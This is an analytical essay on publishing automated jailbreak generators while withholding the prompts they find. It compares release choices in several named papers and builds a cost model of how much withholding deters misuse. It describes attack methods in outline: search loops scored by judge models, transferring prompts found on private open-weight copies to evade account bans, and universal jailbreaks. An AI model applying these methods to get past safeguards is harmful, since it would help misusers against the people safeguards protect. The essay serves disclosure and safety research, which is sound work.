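# Publishing AI attack generators while withholding the prompts they find

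## What an attack generator is, and what its authors can publish or hold back

An attack generator is software, or a trained model, that automatically searches for prompts that defeat an AI model's safeguards. Researchers build attack generators to test those safeguards, and other researchers need the same tools to check the results or test new defences. But the tools work just as well for someone who wants a chatbot's help with fraud. As a compromise, some research groups publish the generator and withhold the prompts it found.

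The clearest case is IHO, an automated attack that a group at the Technical University of Munich described in a June 2026 paper. In *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) offer IHO as a step towards a standard test for comparing defences on equal terms. They explain their release decision in the ethics statement of the version titled *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026). They release the code and the checkpoints (saved copies of the trained attack models) without access restrictions, but do not release the generated prompts and the responses to them as a standalone dataset, "since using them requires no technical skill or compute".

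The Munich group published the rest because they believe that IHO adds only marginal risk to what existing jailbreaks already pose, and that awareness of weak safeguards currently does more for safety than silence. They also call the method structurally straightforward, which presumably means that a competent reader could rebuild it anyway. The claim about marginal risk is in tension with the paper's main result, which is that IHO beats earlier attacks by a wide margin on well-defended models. In a separate discussion of impact, the researchers accept that someone could use IHO to find jailbreak prompts automatically and get around safeguards at scale. The withholding is also not quite complete, because the paper's last appendix prints a few examples.

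The checkpoints are public. The group's Secure Machine Learning Lab lists seven IHO attack models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Three days after the upload, one had 177 downloads and three others had between 14 and 18 each. The evidence that the code is public is slightly weaker. Limbach and colleagues state in the abstract that it is on GitHub, and the Munich Center for Machine Learning links to GitHub from its page for the paper. But in the reproducibility statement, they only promise to release code and checkpoints "upon acceptance".

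### Safeguards and the search for ways around them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safeguard as a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. In a chatbot, the developer usually trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Many developers add a detector, a second program that reads the user's prompt or the model's answer and replaces anything it flags with a refusal. A jailbreak prompt is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. It keeps the request's harmful aim but changes how the request is presented to the model.

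Many people write jailbreak prompts by hand. An attack generator automates this work with a loop. It proposes a prompt, sends it to the target model, scores the answer for harmfulness, and uses the score to guide the next proposal. The loop runs until a prompt works or the budget runs out. Some generators start the search from scratch for each new harmful request. Others, including IHO, use the scores to train a model, so the generator retains what the search found for later use.

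Testing candidate prompts means sending many suspicious prompts to a model, and its owner may notice. OpenAI suspended the account of Limbach and colleagues in Munich during preliminary experiments, even though they held a research access grant for this kind of testing. For similar reasons, they then decided not to test Anthropic's models, and they ran their one commercial test on a cheaper hosted model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

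An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, offers no such check because an attacker can run a private copy that nobody monitors. The developer also cannot patch the copies in use, so a prompt that works on one will keep working for as long as the owner has that copy. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, singles out open-weight models as a case where publishing an attack is especially risky.

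### How researchers count a success

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt, within a stated budget, gets a harmful answer. The budget matters about as much as the percentage. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through a case from the literature with 392 attempts per request. A prompt that succeeds one time in a hundred then has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. They also tried it out on Llama 2 7B Chat, an old open-weight model from Meta. An earlier study had put 160 requests to that model in plain form, one try each, and reported 31% success. With 50 tries per request and the randomness of the answers turned up, Chouldechova and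 colleagues reached 83% without using any jailbreak technique at all. (The two studies used different judges, and many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful to begin with.)

A research group that reports a high success rate at 512 attempts per request, the budget for most of the comparisons in the IHO paper, will also have produced many failed attempts. Someone who copies one of the successful prompts skips those failures, which is part of what makes a withheld prompt valuable. The copied prompt may not work every time, though, because models answer with some randomness.

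An experiment also needs a judge, the model or person that decides which answers count as harmful. Nearly all large experiments use a model because there are too many answers for people to read. Limbach and colleagues use a judge that scores each answer between 0 and 1, and they count scores above 0.8 as successes. Model judges make mistakes, mostly by taking an evasive or useless answer for a harmful one. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, argue that model judges fail to measure robustness reliably. Schwinn is also one of the IHO researchers. In the IHO paper's own human check, automated judges overstated the attack success rate by up to 213%, but a single author did the labelling, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

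A larger budget makes this worse. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred, a useless generator given 512 independent attempts per request would be scored as successful on more than 99% of requests. High success rates at high budgets are therefore weak evidence that a generator finds anything a criminal could use, unless people have read a sample of the answers.

Transfer means that a prompt or generator developed on one model works on another. Without transfer, a prompt found on a free open-weight model would not threaten a commercial service. A universal jailbreak is one reusable prompt or pattern that works across many harmful requests. It is the most valuable thing someone copying a generator could find, because they could use it for whatever they have in mind.

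IHO's prompts are different because the generator produces candidates for one request at a time. The group took its requests from a public set of 100, trained on 60 and kept 40 for testing. A dataset of the successful prompts would mainly help someone whose request was on that list, or who could adapt an example. The group released the trained generator, which is the part of IHO that works across many requests.

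### What a project leaves behind

After its experiments, a research group has a description of the method, the code, often a trained generator, the prompts that worked, and the harmful answers those prompts produced. It can publish any of these without the others.

The models' answers are easy to overlook, but a reader can follow usable instructions for something dangerous without a jailbreak or an AI model. Research groups treat answers differently, and two studies from October 2026, both with funding from the same cyber security centre in Abu Dhabi, took nearly opposite approaches. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) puts the judge's scores in a public archive and the models' answers in a separate one with controlled access. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026), on attacks hidden in sound recordings, includes the answers in its planned release but leaves out the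 recordings that caused them.

The other items differ in how much work remains before a reader has a working jailbreak prompt. With only a description, the reader has to write the software, set up an attacking model, a target and a judge, run the search, and pay for every failed attempt. AI has made the programming easier. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system in which AI agents turn the text of an attack paper into running code. Publishing the code removes the programming but leaves the search, which for IHO includes a training run against a target model.

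A trained generator also removes most of the search. According to Limbach and colleagues, the model needs training only once and can then produce prompts for new requests and new targets. A user only has to run it, collect candidates and try them out. When the group timed the untrained model that IHO builds on, at the prompt length they later adopted, each candidate took about 0.3 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor. Someone with a checkpoint can generate prompts that nobody has written out yet, including prompts for requests the researchers never tested.

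Someone who downloads a generator still needs suitable hardware and enough skill to run it, and a generator trained against weak safeguards does poorly against strong ones. But these obstacles are much smaller than the difficulty of building an attack from a paper.

Maple and colleagues propose testing whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. The Munich group applies much the same test in its remark about skill and compute, but only to the prompts. A checkpoint also reduces the skill and compute required, though by less, and is just as hard to take back once released. Maple and colleagues treated each of their own disclosure decisions as irreversible for that reason.

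### Four combinations

Leaving the answers aside, and counting code and trained models together as the generator, there are four possible combinations.

| | Prompts public | Prompts withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Generator public | UniAttack, the tool in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026): code and a database of generated templates | IHO, from Limbach and colleagues: code and checkpoints, but no dataset of prompts |
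| Generator private | Nearest case: attacks that practitioners report and community members submit, which Maple and colleagues use as source material | The MLCommons benchmark, from Maple and colleagues: prompts, templates and code all closed to the public |

UniAttack is almost completely open, although its logs of prompts and answers are in a password-protected archive. At the other extreme, MLCommons lets only authorised auditors and trusted researchers see its benchmark's attack materials. The benchmark is not a pure example of a secret generator, because MLCommons implements known techniques and does not search for new ones. Much of what it keeps private is a particular version of published ideas.

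A jailbreak that a practitioner devises by hand and reports is a loose example of publishing prompts while keeping the generator private, because there is no software to hold back.

Secrecy about a generator may also not last, because it can lead others to build a public one. The IHO paper mentions a stronger method from 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, which has no public code and relies on a proprietary attack model. Limbach and colleagues write that they built their own public generator partly to close this gap.

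Like IHO, *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) combines a public generator with withheld prompts, in this case its most successful templates. One obvious objection is that people can run or rebuild a published generator to obtain prompts equivalent to the withheld ones, a process called regeneration. The planned release for *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* omits the attack recordings but includes the code, settings and random seeds (the starting numbers that make a computer search repeatable), expressly so that others can derive the recordings again. Withholding the recordings therefore cannot stop anyone able and willing to run the code. At most, it keeps the recordings from people who would use a file they found but would not produce one.

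Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The same reasoning applies to a set of prompts. When the generator is already public, the marginal risk of publishing the prompts too is the additional harm that would follow, which is also the harm that withholding them prevents. That depends on how easily an outsider can regenerate them, and on how many of the people who misuse AI models would do so when they could copy something already posted.

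## What published papers release, and the reasons they give

Researchers who publish an attack generator usually explain their release decision in an ethics or open-science statement near the end of the paper. These statements are a good record of what was released, but much weaker evidence of whether the decision prevented harm, because researchers write them before outsiders have had a chance to use or misuse the release.

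### Four release decisions

In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) presented an early generator of jailbreak templates, which are reusable prompts with a gap for the user's harmful request. They wrote that they were making all their code and models public. They withheld the templates their generator had found, but offered them for research to people with a verified educational email address. Before publishing, they also told the companies whose closed models they had attacked.

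Their reasons for openness were that the method was simple, that earlier papers had already hinted at it, and that it added little harm because handwritten templates on the internet already worked well. The last reason conflicts with the restriction, because there was little point in guarding the new templates if they added so little. The experiments suggest that they did add something, since the generator reached a success rate above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama 2 even when it started from handwritten templates that had failed. The check on email addresses was also light, since a university address doesn't show what someone wants the templates for.

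Owiredu-Ashley (2026), an independent researcher, made a similar choice in *ADVERSA*, with fewer formalities. In the study, an automated attacker held 15 conversations with three commercial models, and four ended in a successful jailbreak. The attack prompts are not public, but researchers who want to replicate the work can ask for them, and the paper describes no check on who is asking. It also omits the descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks and offers summaries of them only to verified AI safety researchers.

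In this case the attacker probably matters more than the prompts. Owiredu-Ashley trained it because GPT-4, in preliminary tests, refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. The training took about ten hours on one data-centre graphics processor. The introduction lists the trained attacker among the released items, along with the code and the scoring records. If so, the release removes a real obstacle for anyone automating attacks, and leaves out the wording of a handful of prompts. (The attacker is not a very strong one. It failed in 11 of the 15 conversations, and with one conversation per task and model the success rate is little more than an anecdote.)

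Owiredu-Ashley did not notify any of the three developers, reasoning that the general ways of framing a successful request were already well documented, but withheld the prompts, saying their exact wording could give attackers "operational uplift". These positions are compatible but awkward to hold together, because if the exact wording makes a prompt useful to an attacker, a developer would also want it to test and repair its model.

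*ContextualJailbreak*, from the University of Murcia and IBM, shares its withheld templates only with the affected AI providers. It publicly releases the full code, the settings, step-by-step instructions and a small redacted set of synthetic examples. Its appendices also print the instructions that drive the search.

They say they withheld the templates because these would pose a "severe deployment risk" in the wrong hands, and they have better evidence for this than most. They replayed the 40 highest-scoring attacks found on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, unchanged on commercial models. According to their automated judge, 90% worked on GPT-4o mini and 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but under 20% worked on two Claude models. Their search also aims for universal jailbreaks, unlike IHO's.

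However, the code is public, and so is the model on which the team found these attacks. In the ethics appendix, the team says the main remaining risk is that others will adapt the paper's high-level ideas. Neither that appendix nor the one on open science discusses the simpler possibility that someone could use the public code and model to regenerate the attacks.

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* makes nearly the opposite choice with its generator, UniAttack. It publishes the templates but encrypts the logs of prompts and answers. It calls the template library "desensitized" because placeholders replace every harmful request in it.

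That removes very little, because a reusable template is meant to have a gap for the user's own request. The team's repository also contains a set of harmful requests to fill the gap, and a demonstration script that runs once the user supplies an access key for a commercial model. The team reports that UniAttack succeeded on more than 85% of requests for seven of the eight mainstream models it tested, and needed between one and three queries per success on average. Many of those models were old by the time the paper came out, so the templates may do worse on current ones.

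The encrypted logs are another odd case. The team says the password is for reviewers and appears only in the paper's appendix. That protects the logs only while the paper is confidential. The space for the password appears to be blank in the public version, so perhaps the team removed it.

| Generator | Public, according to its authors | Held back | Who can get the rest | Developers told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
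| GPTFuzzer, from Yu and colleagues | Code and models | Templates the generator found | People with a verified educational address | Yes, before publication |
| ADVERSA, from Owiredu-Ashley | Code, scoring records, trained attacker | Attack prompts, two task descriptions | Researchers who ask the author | No |
| *ContextualJailbreak* | Code, settings, a few redacted examples | Successful templates | Affected AI providers | Yes, including the templates |
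| UniAttack, from *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* | Code, templates, harmful requests | Logs of prompts and answers | Reviewers | Yes, from January 2026 |

The Murcia and Shanghai teams both say they are balancing reproducibility against misuse. One concludes that successful templates are too dangerous to publish, and the other that defenders need to see them. Neither team's statement includes an estimate of how many people would misuse a public template or how long an outsider would need to produce an equivalent, so the statements can't settle the disagreement. The two papers that offer prompts on request can't settle it either. They state an intention to share, but not whether anyone asked, whether anyone was turned away, or whether a restricted template leaked.

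### The case for publishing the prompts as well

Some researchers think withholding prompts is a mistake. The best-known example is JailbreakBench, a 2024 public benchmark for comparing jailbreak attacks and defences, which publishes successful prompts. JailbreakBench argues that most attack code is already open, so publishing the prompts gives attackers nothing new, and that the prompts help developers train better defences.

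Robey's doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), which includes JailbreakBench as a chapter, gives good evidence for part of this argument. Another chapter presents PAIR, a public attack generator that took an average of 34 seconds and about three cents to find a working prompt for a request in the benchmark. A published PAIR prompt therefore saved someone with PAIR installed about that much time and money. The argument is weaker for GCG, an older public generator, because Robey notes that it needs specialised hardware and tends to run for much longer, so publishing its prompts saves an attacker more.

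The Munich group said it withheld IHO's prompts because a ready-made prompt takes no skill to use. That is also the obvious reply to the JailbreakBench argument, which applies to people who could run the code but leaves out those who would only copy a prompt. Nothing in the argument shows that there are few such people.

The quality of the prompts already in circulation also matters. In 2023, Yu and colleagues could plausibly say that handwritten templates were already potent. But in *ContextualJailbreak*, a standard collection of handwritten jailbreaks succeeded on 8% of requests to gpt-oss-120b, while the team's generator succeeded on 90%. That collection is only a sample of what people have posted online, and the same automated judge scored both. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the withheld templates would have given anyone who copied them something hard to find elsewhere.

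If public code makes the prompts easy for attackers to reproduce, defenders can reproduce them easily too, so publishing the prompts helps both groups less. This weakens the argument for publishing them to train defences. A fixed public set still lets different groups test their defences on identical inputs and lets small teams skip the search. Private sharing, which the Murcia researchers chose, reaches the large AI companies but leaves out academics who build defences and anyone who runs an open-weight model.

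It is unclear how much it would help to train models to resist known templates. Yu and colleagues judged such training expensive and unlikely to cover undiscovered templates. They also showed that one template, which had stopped working after a ChatGPT update, worked again once they added some text.

Published prompts can also help skilled attackers, a point neither side of this argument mentions much. GPTFuzzer started from handwritten templates posted online, and UniAttack drew on attacks from earlier papers. A prompt that no longer works by itself can still be a useful starting point for a search.

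The case for publishing is strongest for prompts that a cheap public tool produces in seconds and that work mainly on old models, and weakest for reusable templates that work on current commercial services. Those templates would also be the most interesting to study, so authors can expect pressure to release them.

### What conferences ask for

Some of the pressure to release material comes from conferences. USENIX, which runs one of the leading computer security conferences, tells authors for 2026 to share their artifacts (the code, data and other material behind the results) when they submit a paper. If something is missing, they have to explain why in an "Open Science" appendix. Acceptable reasons include licensing restrictions and the need to keep attackers from using a method before defences are in place. Acceptance depends on keeping whatever they do share public.

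Under a separate USENIX call for artifacts, authors who withhold material must give a reason that the reviewers accept. If the reviewers disagree, the authors must provide the material or the paper will not be published. Authors with a good reason to withhold something must still publish the rest, such as source code. For sensitive items, the call recommends an archive with restricted access, kept apart from the public material.

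By contrast, the ethics rules require every 2026 submission to include an appendix on ethics, normally with an analysis of who could gain or suffer from the work. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the rules of six security conferences and reports that the USENIX conference requires authors to list their mitigations or the risks they have left unmitigated. ACM CCS, another major security conference, asks for ethics reporting only where it applies and refers authors to the USENIX rules for details. All six conferences can reject a paper that does not meet their ethics rules.

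Publishing an attack generator's code while withholding the prompts it finds gives researchers something to report in both their open-science and ethics appendices. Reviewers may object that they cannot check the work if everything is withheld, while researchers who release everything have little mitigation to describe. *ContextualJailbreak* has an ethics appendix that follows the 2026 USENIX policy, and the UniAttack paper cites the ACM CCS open-science policy.

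The rules can't fully explain the compromise, though. Yu and colleagues settled on the same one in 2023, before USENIX introduced its open-science policy in 2025, and Owiredu-Ashley appeals to the norms of research on attacks against machine learning, not to any conference's rules. The rules probably reinforced a habit researchers already had.

Submission rules that treat source code as the harmless part of a release make sense for a study built on interview transcripts or a company's private data. They may be misplaced for an attack generator, because its code lets others regenerate the withheld prompts. Authors could argue that the code is too dangerous to publish, and the rules' wording about attack methods seems to allow this, but they would have to persuade reviewers while giving them less material to assess.

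The accepted reason also applies only until defences are in place. None of the four generator papers gives a date or condition for releasing what it withholds. For open-weight models, which the developer cannot patch, it is hard to see what the condition would be.

All this affects how far readers can rely on a release statement. Authors typically have about a page and are writing for people who can reject the paper, so they have good reason to name a risk, attach a mitigation and move on. The statement may still be sincere, but readers can infer little from a confident tone.

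In its preliminary call for 2027, USENIX still requires an appendix on open science but only recommends one on ethics. If the final rules keep that wording, authors will have to explain why they withhold anything, but may be able to say less about the dangers of what they release.

### Two audits of what authors report

Four papers chosen for their relevance cannot show what is normal practice. Two audits covered larger samples, although neither was designed to sample jailbreak generators.

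Happe and Cito examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks by themselves, usually for authorised security testing. They found 35 through a database of published research and the other 19, all preprints, by following citations to two early papers. Happe then scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether it mentions possible misuse and whether it advises defenders. Two AI models scored the papers separately, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

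Of the 54 papers, 31 (57%) acknowledged that the work was dual-use, meaning that people could use it for harm as well as defence, but only 8 (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. Many more (91%) described precautions that protected their own experiments, such as running the agent in an isolated environment.

The audit also compares papers that released their code or attack prompts with papers that did not. There were 27 in each group.

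| | Released code or prompts (27 papers) | Did not release (27 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged dual use | 19 (70%) | 12 (44%) |
| Reported a concrete countermeasure | 4 (15%) | 4 (15%) |
| Reported a concrete countermeasure or general advice for defenders | 11 (41%) | 7 (26%) |

The table is weak evidence that researchers who release their tools are more careful. Of the 27 papers in the right-hand column, 23 don't mention whether the code is available. The researchers may have withheld it out of caution or never tidied it up for release. The other four state that they refused or restricted access for security reasons. Happe and Cito count a stated refusal as a countermeasure, and the column contains no other concrete ones. The gap in the bottom row is four papers, which could easily be chance.

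Happe and Cito calculate a charitable upper limit by assuming that researchers deliberately withheld the code for every paper without public code, and by counting general advice as a countermeasure. The share of papers with some countermeasure then rises from 15% to 70%. The true figure for deliberate caution is somewhere in between, but the papers don't contain enough information to determine it.

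Six papers in the released group printed their attack prompts without publishing the full code, while IHO did the reverse. These prompts are mostly instructions to the attacking agent and need not be jailbreak prompts. Nine papers bypassed a model's safeguards to get the agent to cooperate, and none reports telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see such bypasses as a by-product not worth reporting.

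*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit, found a similar silence in 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024. The team searched the field's main archive for terms associated with common types of attack, and included papers on defences. They estimate that the sample covers at least 35% of the security papers at the field's main conferences.

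None of the 80 papers declares a coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately to those who can fix it before they publish. Lent and colleagues found no discussion of ethics in 41 of them. The lack of disclosure is less damning than it sounds, because many of the papers attacked either small models that the researchers had trained themselves, which left no outside developer to tell, or old public models such as BERT, a Google model from 2018. But papers that attacked newer commercial models did not mention disclosure either. Some of those researchers may have told the developer without saying so in the paper, and an audit of published text would miss that.

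Lent and colleagues also found that 36% of the papers had no usable public code, counting those with broken links or empty repositories. They regard this as a failing, because defenders then lose time rebuilding an attack that criminals may already be working on. Happe and Cito give credit for withholding code if the authors cite security as the reason. A group that withheld its attack generator and gave that reason would therefore do well in Happe and Cito's audit but badly in Lent and colleagues' audit.

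## A cost model of what withholding adds once the tool is public

A cost model can't say how much harm withholding prevents without data on misusers, but it does show what the answer depends on.

### Two prices for a working prompt

Someone who wants a jailbreak prompt will usually get it in whichever way takes the least effort and risk. Copying a posted prompt takes a few minutes, while regenerating one with the public tool requires setting the tool up, running queries and judging the results, with some risk of being caught.

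Call the cost of copying C, the cost of regeneration R, and the most that a particular person is willing to spend W. Withholding the prompts stops that person only if

C ≤ W < R

Someone with W below C would not bother to copy a prompt either. Someone with W at or above R loses some time but gets a prompt anyway. The protection therefore depends on how many people have a W between C and R, and on how much harm they would have done.

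R also can't exceed the cost of using an alternative, however hard the generator is to run. If an older posted prompt works nearly as well, or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed gives the same help, withholding may stop almost nobody.

The closest published model comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, and it measures every cost in time. In their model, the expected yearly harm is

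a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts to cause harm in a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t. Safeguards work by using up time. If a project takes 100 hours with an unrestricted model, and getting round the safeguards takes another 20, the person needs 120 hours for the same chance of success.

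To estimate the extra hours, Clymer and colleagues propose paying a red team (people hired to attack the safeguards) to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and timing them. The developer would not actually ban the red team's accounts. It would tell members when a real user would have lost the account, and add the time that a second team needed to get a new one. A developer could price withholding in the same way, by giving one red team the public generator and another the withheld prompts as well, and comparing their times. (Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the same goes for the simpler one here.)

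Ordinary hacking offers some evidence that one-off set-up work deters even people who attack computers for money. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue that a new exploit takes much more work to write than to reuse, so attackers who target large numbers of computers keep the old one until it stops being profitable. They tested this on two million attack records from the security company Symantec and found that, for around 800 days after an attack, a computer was more likely to face another attack on the same vulnerability than one on a new vulnerability. These attackers also seldom build their own tools and mostly use shared ones.

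This evidence is limited because Symantec's data date from 2013 or earlier, and because writing an exploit is much harder than running someone else's generator. Allodi and colleagues also exclude specialised groups that pick a few valuable targets and have the resources to develop attacks for them. Those groups have a high W, so withholding prompts would hardly slow them.

### How many attempts a search takes

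The cost of regeneration depends heavily on p, which from here on is the share of generated prompts that work. If attempts are independent, the average number needed for one success is 1/p. Someone who wants to be fairly sure of success has to budget for more. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the number needed to keep that chance down to d is

n = ln(d) / ln(1 − p)

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.02, a search takes 50 attempts on average, but stopping at 50 gives only about a 64% chance of success. Reaching 95% takes 149 attempts.

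For an automated tool, 149 attempts are not many. The Munich group measured 0.3 seconds per candidate for the untrained model behind IHO, so generating 149 candidates would take about 45 seconds. The target model and the judge also need time, but setting up the tool is likely to take longer than the search unless p is very small.

The formula is too optimistic when requests differ in difficulty. If p is 0.04 for half the requests and zero for the other half, the average is still 0.02, but half the searches never succeed. But a generator that learns from failed attempts can raise p as it goes.

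The total also depends on how many requests the person has:

R = set-up cost + (number of requests × cost per attempt) / p

At p = 0.02, someone with 20 harmful requests needs about 1,000 attempts to regenerate a prompt for each, but could instead copy one universal jailbreak and use it for all 20. Universal jailbreaks are presumably rarer than prompts that work for a single request. If one generated prompt in 10,000 were universal, finding one with 95% confidence would take nearly 30,000 attempts, so withholding a universal jailbreak would protect much more than withholding a single-request prompt.

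Judging the answers adds less work than one might expect. Suppose p = 0.02 and an automated judge catches every success but also flags 5% of the failures. About seven in ten flagged answers are then useless, but a person who needs one good answer has to read only three or four on average. It is harder for a novice to assess a technical answer, but someone who copied the prompt would have that problem too.

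Account bans can add more time. Suppose a provider closes an account after every ten failed attempts. At p = 0.02, the average search uses up four or five accounts, and if each takes two hours to replace, the bans add about nine hours. An attacker can avoid most of this delay by searching on a private copy of an open-weight model and trying only the successful prompts on the commercial service. If half of those prompts transfer, the attacker needs two attempts there on average. The delay from bans therefore depends on how often prompts transfer, which varied widely between commercial models in *ContextualJailbreak*.

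### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if they had a jailbreak prompt, and the public generator takes four hours to set up and run.

| Time each person will spend | People | Average harm per person | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 700 | 1 | 700 |
| One working day | 250 | 5 | 1,250 |
| One month | 50 | 200 | 10,000 |

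Withholding the prompts stops the 700 people who will spend only ten minutes. They are 70% of the people but cause only about 6% of the harm (700 out of 11,950), because the 50 most determined people cause most of it and can easily spare four hours.

The gap between the two percentages depends on assuming that people who try harder also do more damage. That seems reasonable for a complicated crime, but less so for harassment or simple fraud, where a few minutes with a chatbot may be enough. If everyone caused the same harm, withholding would prevent 70% of it.

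The example also assumes that losing four hours doesn't reduce the damage done by anyone who has time to spare. Clymer and colleagues' approach more realistically subtracts those hours from the time available for the crime. If harm falls in proportion to the time lost, people with an eight-hour day do half as much damage, and people with a month of 160 working hours do 2.5% less. Withholding the prompts then prevents about 13% of the harm.

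A bigger weakness is that the example accounts only for people's willingness to spend time. A determined person may still lack the skill to run the generator. If half of the 50 most determined people could copy a prompt but never get the generator working, withholding would prevent 48% of the harm.

| Change to the invented example | People stopped | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 6% |
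| Set-up takes five minutes | 0% | 0% |
| Lost time reduces the harm people do | 70% | 13% |
| The provider bans accounts as described above, and nobody searches privately | 84% | 12% |
| The generator is private, and building one takes two weeks | 95% | 16% |
| Half of the most determined group can't run the generator | 73% | 48% |

The row for a private generator shows that, in this example, withholding the prompts would also stop the 250 people who have only a day if the tool weren't public. Publishing the generator gives up that protection, which is worth more than the protection that withholding the prompts still provides. Different numbers could easily reverse this result, but research groups that consider only whether to release the prompts miss the comparison.

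An average of 200 also doesn't show how the harm is spread within the group, and one of the 50 people might account for nearly all of it. Maple and colleagues dealt with this for the MLCommons benchmark by judging each disclosure on its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. They considered, among other things, whether attackers mainly lack information or materials, and how sophisticated the likely attackers are.

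Under that rule, withholding the prompts alone looks weak. Clymer and colleagues define an attempt at large-scale harm as a project of more than two weeks, and someone that persistent has time to run a generator. Worst-case reasoning therefore better supports restricting the generator as well, as MLCommons does. Withholding only the prompts might still stop a determined person with no technical skill, but AI coding help probably makes that case less common.

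Replacing the invented numbers would take considerable work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes one method for cyberattacks. It estimates the risk without AI from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review, then estimates how much AI adds from AI benchmark results and a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds. For withholding, the size of the first group would be the hardest number to estimate, because people who give up after ten minutes leave few traces and field reports on misuse give only indirect evidence about them.

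### When someone else posts a prompt

So far the model assumes that withheld prompts stay off the internet, but the authors control only their own copies. Anyone who regenerates a working prompt can post it, and then people with only ten minutes can copy it.

If each of N people independently has a probability q of posting a working prompt, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)^N

With 200 users and q = 1%, the chance of a post is about 87%. If the post appeared before the 700 people in the invented example went looking, and they found it, withholding would have stopped none of them. Averaged over the cases with and without a post, withholding would prevent less than 1% of the harm. Having 200 users is plausible, since one IHO checkpoint had 177 downloads within three days, although not every download means a user who gets results.

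The person who posts the prompt may mean no harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) apply the same formula to people who all want the common good but judge it with some error. Each can act alone, so the person most optimistic about the action determines whether it happens. In one of their examples, with a group of four there is about an even chance that someone does something harmful. A student who thinks defenders need to see the prompts could post them and undo the caution of everyone else who has run the tool.

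Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, adds time to this kind of calculation. In that model, each person who knows a secret has a small, constant chance of revealing it in each period. If each of 200 users has a 0.1% chance per month of posting a prompt, the chance that at least one has appeared passes 50% after about four months and reaches 89% after a year. More users would shorten both times. Grimes used a much smaller chance per person, but for imagined conspirators who were trying to keep a secret, which users of a public generator have not promised to do.

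Both calculations assume independence, which is doubtful because users read the same forums and pick up the same norms. Suppose there is an even chance that they belong to a cautious community, where each has a 0.1% chance of posting, or a careless one, where each has a 1.9% chance. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one post among 200 users falls from 87% to 58%. A constant monthly risk is also doubtful, because people are probably most likely to share a result when they have just found it.

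Posted prompts matter less if developers soon block them. With 200 users and q = 1%, two posts are expected. If these arrive at random over a year and each works for a week, a working prompt is available about 4% of the time. If each works for six months, the figure is 63%. On open-weight models, where the developer can't block anything, a single post is enough to keep a working prompt available.

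Withholding prompts probably prevents less damage when the developer blocks prompts quickly. If the developer can block a reposted prompt within a week, it can probably do the same to prompts the authors publish. The public generator matters more in this case, because its users can replace a blocked prompt, while copiers have to wait for someone to post another.

How much a week matters depends on the crime. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared for a well-protected AI assistant. With their example settings, the yearly risk took three months to cross their limit, because the misuse they had in mind takes a novice a long time. That gives a developer time to react. But they note that the argument fails for harm that someone can cause in a few days, and writing a batch of scam messages may take only an afternoon.

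### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

The cost model leaves out any benefit to defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) is the best-known attempt to weigh the benefits to attackers and defenders. It was written after OpenAI initially withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. Critics of that decision borrowed arguments from software security, where researchers often publish flaws after warning the vendor. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments also apply to AI.

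On the attackers' side, they ask first whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or from each other, and then whether attackers could understand and use what is published. They place the people who gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Code that needs almost no skill to use extends this zone down to "script kiddies", unskilled people who run other people's attacks.

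In the cost model, withholding prompts makes a difference only for people whose ability falls between C and R. For jailbreak prompts, C is close to zero. Without a public generator, R is the ability to invent or rebuild an attack. Publishing the generator lowers R to the ability to run the generator, so withholding the prompts affects fewer people.

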